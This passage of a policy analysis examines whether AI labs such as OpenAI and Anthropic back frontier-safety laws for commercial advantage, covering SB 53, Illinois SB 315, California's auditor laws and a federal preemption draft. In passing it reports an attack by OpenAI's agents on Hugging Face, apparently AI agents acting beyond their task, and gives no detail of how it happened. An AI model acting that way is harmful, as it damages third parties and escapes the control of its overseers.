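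The final Act did cover those models, but it left much of the detail to a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society worked on the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the European Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker version. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported a similar charge from Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then signed the code, while Meta refused. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American developer to sign.

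OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules and later signed up to the result, which fits the bargaining reply well. But the campaigners in these reports did not join the companies at the end, and accused them of weakening the law. Most of these campaigners also work on digital rights or corporate power, so the episode is weak evidence about AI safety groups.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Encode co-sponsored the first and helped draft the second.

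SB 53 kept the parts of the earlier bill that relied on disclosure. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the law's main requirements. AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and explain how they protect their models from theft. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

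In SB 53, Wiener dropped most of what the labs had disliked in SB 1047, which The Hill calls much stricter. SB 53 doesn't ban releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or require an annual audit, and it gives companies longer to report most incidents. The title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the change fairly.

SB 53 therefore tests Garrison Lovely's explanation for the fight over SB 1047, that labs fear liability more than regulation. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature. Their response suggests that liability was a large part of the objection to SB 1047. However, OpenAI "did not endorse the bill" (Fortune, 2025).

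### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

OpenAI's account of its position has changed. The main evidence from the time is Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025. In it, Chris Lehane did not mention SB 53. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI presented this as a call for harmonisation. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the bill.

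In the letter, OpenAI asked Newsom for an exemption, not a veto, so "harmonisation" is not a false description. But OpenAI had already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks, and had announced that it would sign the EU code. Under its own proposal, it would have counted as compliant on the day the law took effect, and California could have lost its power to enforce the new duties against one of the main companies they were meant to bind. That is close to opposition in practice. In the same month, OpenAI was using a subpoena to demand Encode's documents about SB 53.

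Lehane also urged the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear". A lab that wanted SB 53 to keep out smaller competitors would not have asked for that. In September 2026 he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The company did support it in 2026, but not while the bill was before the legislature.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three states' laws. All three require large developers to publish safety plans, but only Illinois requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. SB 315 also requires developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally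 and to send them monthly updates on the company's response.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). StateScoop reported that AI safety organisations supported it too. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, the trade group that had lobbied against SB 1047, objected to the audits, complaining that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

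*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York legislators passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, then removed it during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. It also reports that the technology lobby fought SB 315 fiercely, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the fight.

SB 315 is hard to reconcile with the bargaining reply, because OpenAI accepted a stricter law than the one it had tried to avoid in California. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face can't explain the change, because it happened in July and OpenAI had already told Illinois senators in April that it was open to state action. OpenAI may have accepted the audits because they check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, which is easy to do if the plan promises little.

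Liability may have mattered more to OpenAI. That same April, it backed a different Illinois bill, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Accepting audits while seeking protection from lawsuits largely fits Lovely's explanation.

OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support state laws that resembled each other. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress can then adopt it. He warns states against "policy creep", or provisions that go beyond a shared core of safety plans, incident reports and audits. This is bargaining for a single set of rules with a limit on how far they go, and it does not single out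 smaller competitors.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who audit AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the state, keep records for ten years and have no financial interest that could bias the result. Auditors can also apply for a higher, voluntary status as an "independent verification organization". Neither law obliges an AI developer to have an audit, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

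Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. None of these three news reports names a safety group that supported or opposed the bills.

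The labs gave up very little by supporting these laws. The new duties fall on auditors, and a developer that chooses to have an audit may reduce its legal liability for harm. A large lab can afford that protection more easily than a small firm, which gives incumbents a modest advantage. Nine days later Newsom ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside the labs and creating a government-verified "kill switch". The labs' response to measures like those would be better evidence of what they will accept.

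### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

OpenAI has proposed stricter rules as well as endorsing other people's bills. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

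Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a moat, because new companies would have to pay for staff, technology and review committees that OpenAI already has. He also thought the protections might be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, so he might gain from stricter rules. His argument about start-ups depends on California extending the duties to smaller companies, since SB 53's main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Without that extension, OpenAI's proposal would mainly raise the costs of large competitors that do less monitoring.

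In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress, before it adjourned, to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He wanted the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

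Three weeks later, AI executives at the White House endorsed a federal approach based on industry self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a voluntary accord there. A company that signs such an accord may still want a binding law, but signing makes OpenAI's call for legislation look less urgent than its wording suggests. A better measure of that urgency would be how much OpenAI spends lobbying for a particular bill.

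The labs also discussed slowing down together. In July 2026 lab employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Anthropic told Politico in September that the industry should find a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models. "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, since competitors that agree to delay their products may be restricting competition. Such an agreement would come closer to Andreessen's "cartel" than any of the state laws do. But it would protect the leading labs only if it also held back the companies behind them, which would otherwise have time to catch up.

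### Who wants federal preemption?

The main remaining dispute is over federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The White House has pushed for it hardest. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. But an executive order can't substitute for an act of Congress, and senators had already rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1.

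Large technology companies have lobbied for preemption too. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that differing state rules could disrupt innovation and harm American competitiveness. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI proposes that Congress build national rules from the laws of California, New York and Illinois and have a stronger CAISI enforce them. In return, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. The blogger, who often writes about AI risk, thought this could be an acceptable minimum deal if the details were good. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first enacts stronger safeguards.

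The parties also disagree about whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor would set a minimum that states could exceed, while a ceiling would stop states from adding stricter rules. A company that expects states to keep adding duties would benefit much more from a ceiling.

### The federal draft and why safety groups rejected it

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft paired safety duties with preemption.

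The draft's safety duties were stricter than any state's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would check developers' compliance every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would receive $300 million over three years.

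In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new standards. The preemption, audits and transparency duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

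OpenAI called the work a "productive step forward", but safety groups criticized the draft. Brad Carson, who leads both Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a "federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaced.

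Leicht thinks this choice was damaging, though he accepts that the groups had tactical reasons for it. He objects that Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against Trahan ignored the draft's safety benefits and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with images of a vigil for dead children. He doubts the draft would have passed anyway. He mainly worries that other politicians will see what happened to Trahan and decide not to offer safety groups a compromise.

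Carson's objection and Leicht's criticism are both reasonable because they weigh different risks. A three-year ceiling would be dangerous if states were about to pass much stronger laws or if Congress let the federal duties lapse, but rejecting it would also be dangerous if a disaster happened before anyone passed something better.

The rejection of the bill is important evidence against parallel support. The bill had stricter audit rules than Illinois had enacted, and OpenAI had welcomed it. If the advocates' role was to give moral cover to whatever the labs could accept, they should have welcomed it too. Instead, a leading group campaigned against one of its authors over preemption, the clause the industry most wanted. But Anthropic also had objections to preemption, so the episode is much weaker evidence against the single-firm version.

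### Congress after the November elections

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, came out on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size.

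Reactions to this bill were warmer. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, also welcomed the bill. It liked the plan to license competing verifiers and revoke the licences of those whose work failed, but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

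The elections then strengthened Trahan's position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

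That would turn the ceiling into a floor, as Carson had wanted. The safety groups' decision to wait now looks better than it did when Leicht criticised it, although no law has passed yet. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill. OpenAI's response will be informative, because a floor would give it national rules without the protection from stricter state laws that it has asked for.

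### Do the agreed rules protect incumbents?

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. The earlier fight over SB 1047 doesn't disprove this parallel support. Whether the labs are also bootleggers, backing rules that benefit them commercially, depends on who bears the cost of those measures.

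| Measure | Who has the main duties | Independent audits | Labs | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million | None | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI asked for another way to comply | Encode helped draft it |
| SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Safety organisations supported it |
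| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic supported them | No group prominent on either side |
| June 2026 federal draft | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every six months | OpenAI welcomed it cautiously | Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it |

The revenue threshold in SB 53 and SB 315 makes them a poor barrier to entry. A start-up that raised $1 billion and trained a frontier model before selling anything would escape their main duties. SB 1047 could have covered such a company, because its threshold depended on the cost of training a model. As the labs came to accept regulation, the rules became easier on newcomers, the opposite of what the moat theory predicts.

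The fines do favour the biggest companies slightly. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training a model, but those in Illinois and in the federal draft have fixed limits. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $30 billion. Audits and compliance staff are also a bigger burden for a company that has just crossed the threshold. This could help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against a mid-sized competitor, though that competitor would already earn $500 million a year.

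OpenAI has sought preemption of state rules and limits on liability, which would mainly lower its own costs. Both would also help smaller developers, who are less able to follow 50 sets of state rules or survive a large lawsuit. If this is regulatory capture, it works through weak rules, as most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. The removal of New York's audit requirement is the best evidence of such capture. But under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture also requires an outcome that harms the public, and a lab's support for a law does not show that the law causes such harm.

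A rule that allowed the government to hold back new models until they passed a test would more plausibly protect the leading labs from competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's September proposals. A lab with a large testing staff and established ties to CAISI would probably pass such a gate faster than a newcomer. If Congress applied the gate only to the handful of companies Lehane described, start-ups would not have to wait. If Congress lowered the threshold to cover smaller companies and the leading labs supported the change, the critics would have evidence that the laws passed so far do not provide.
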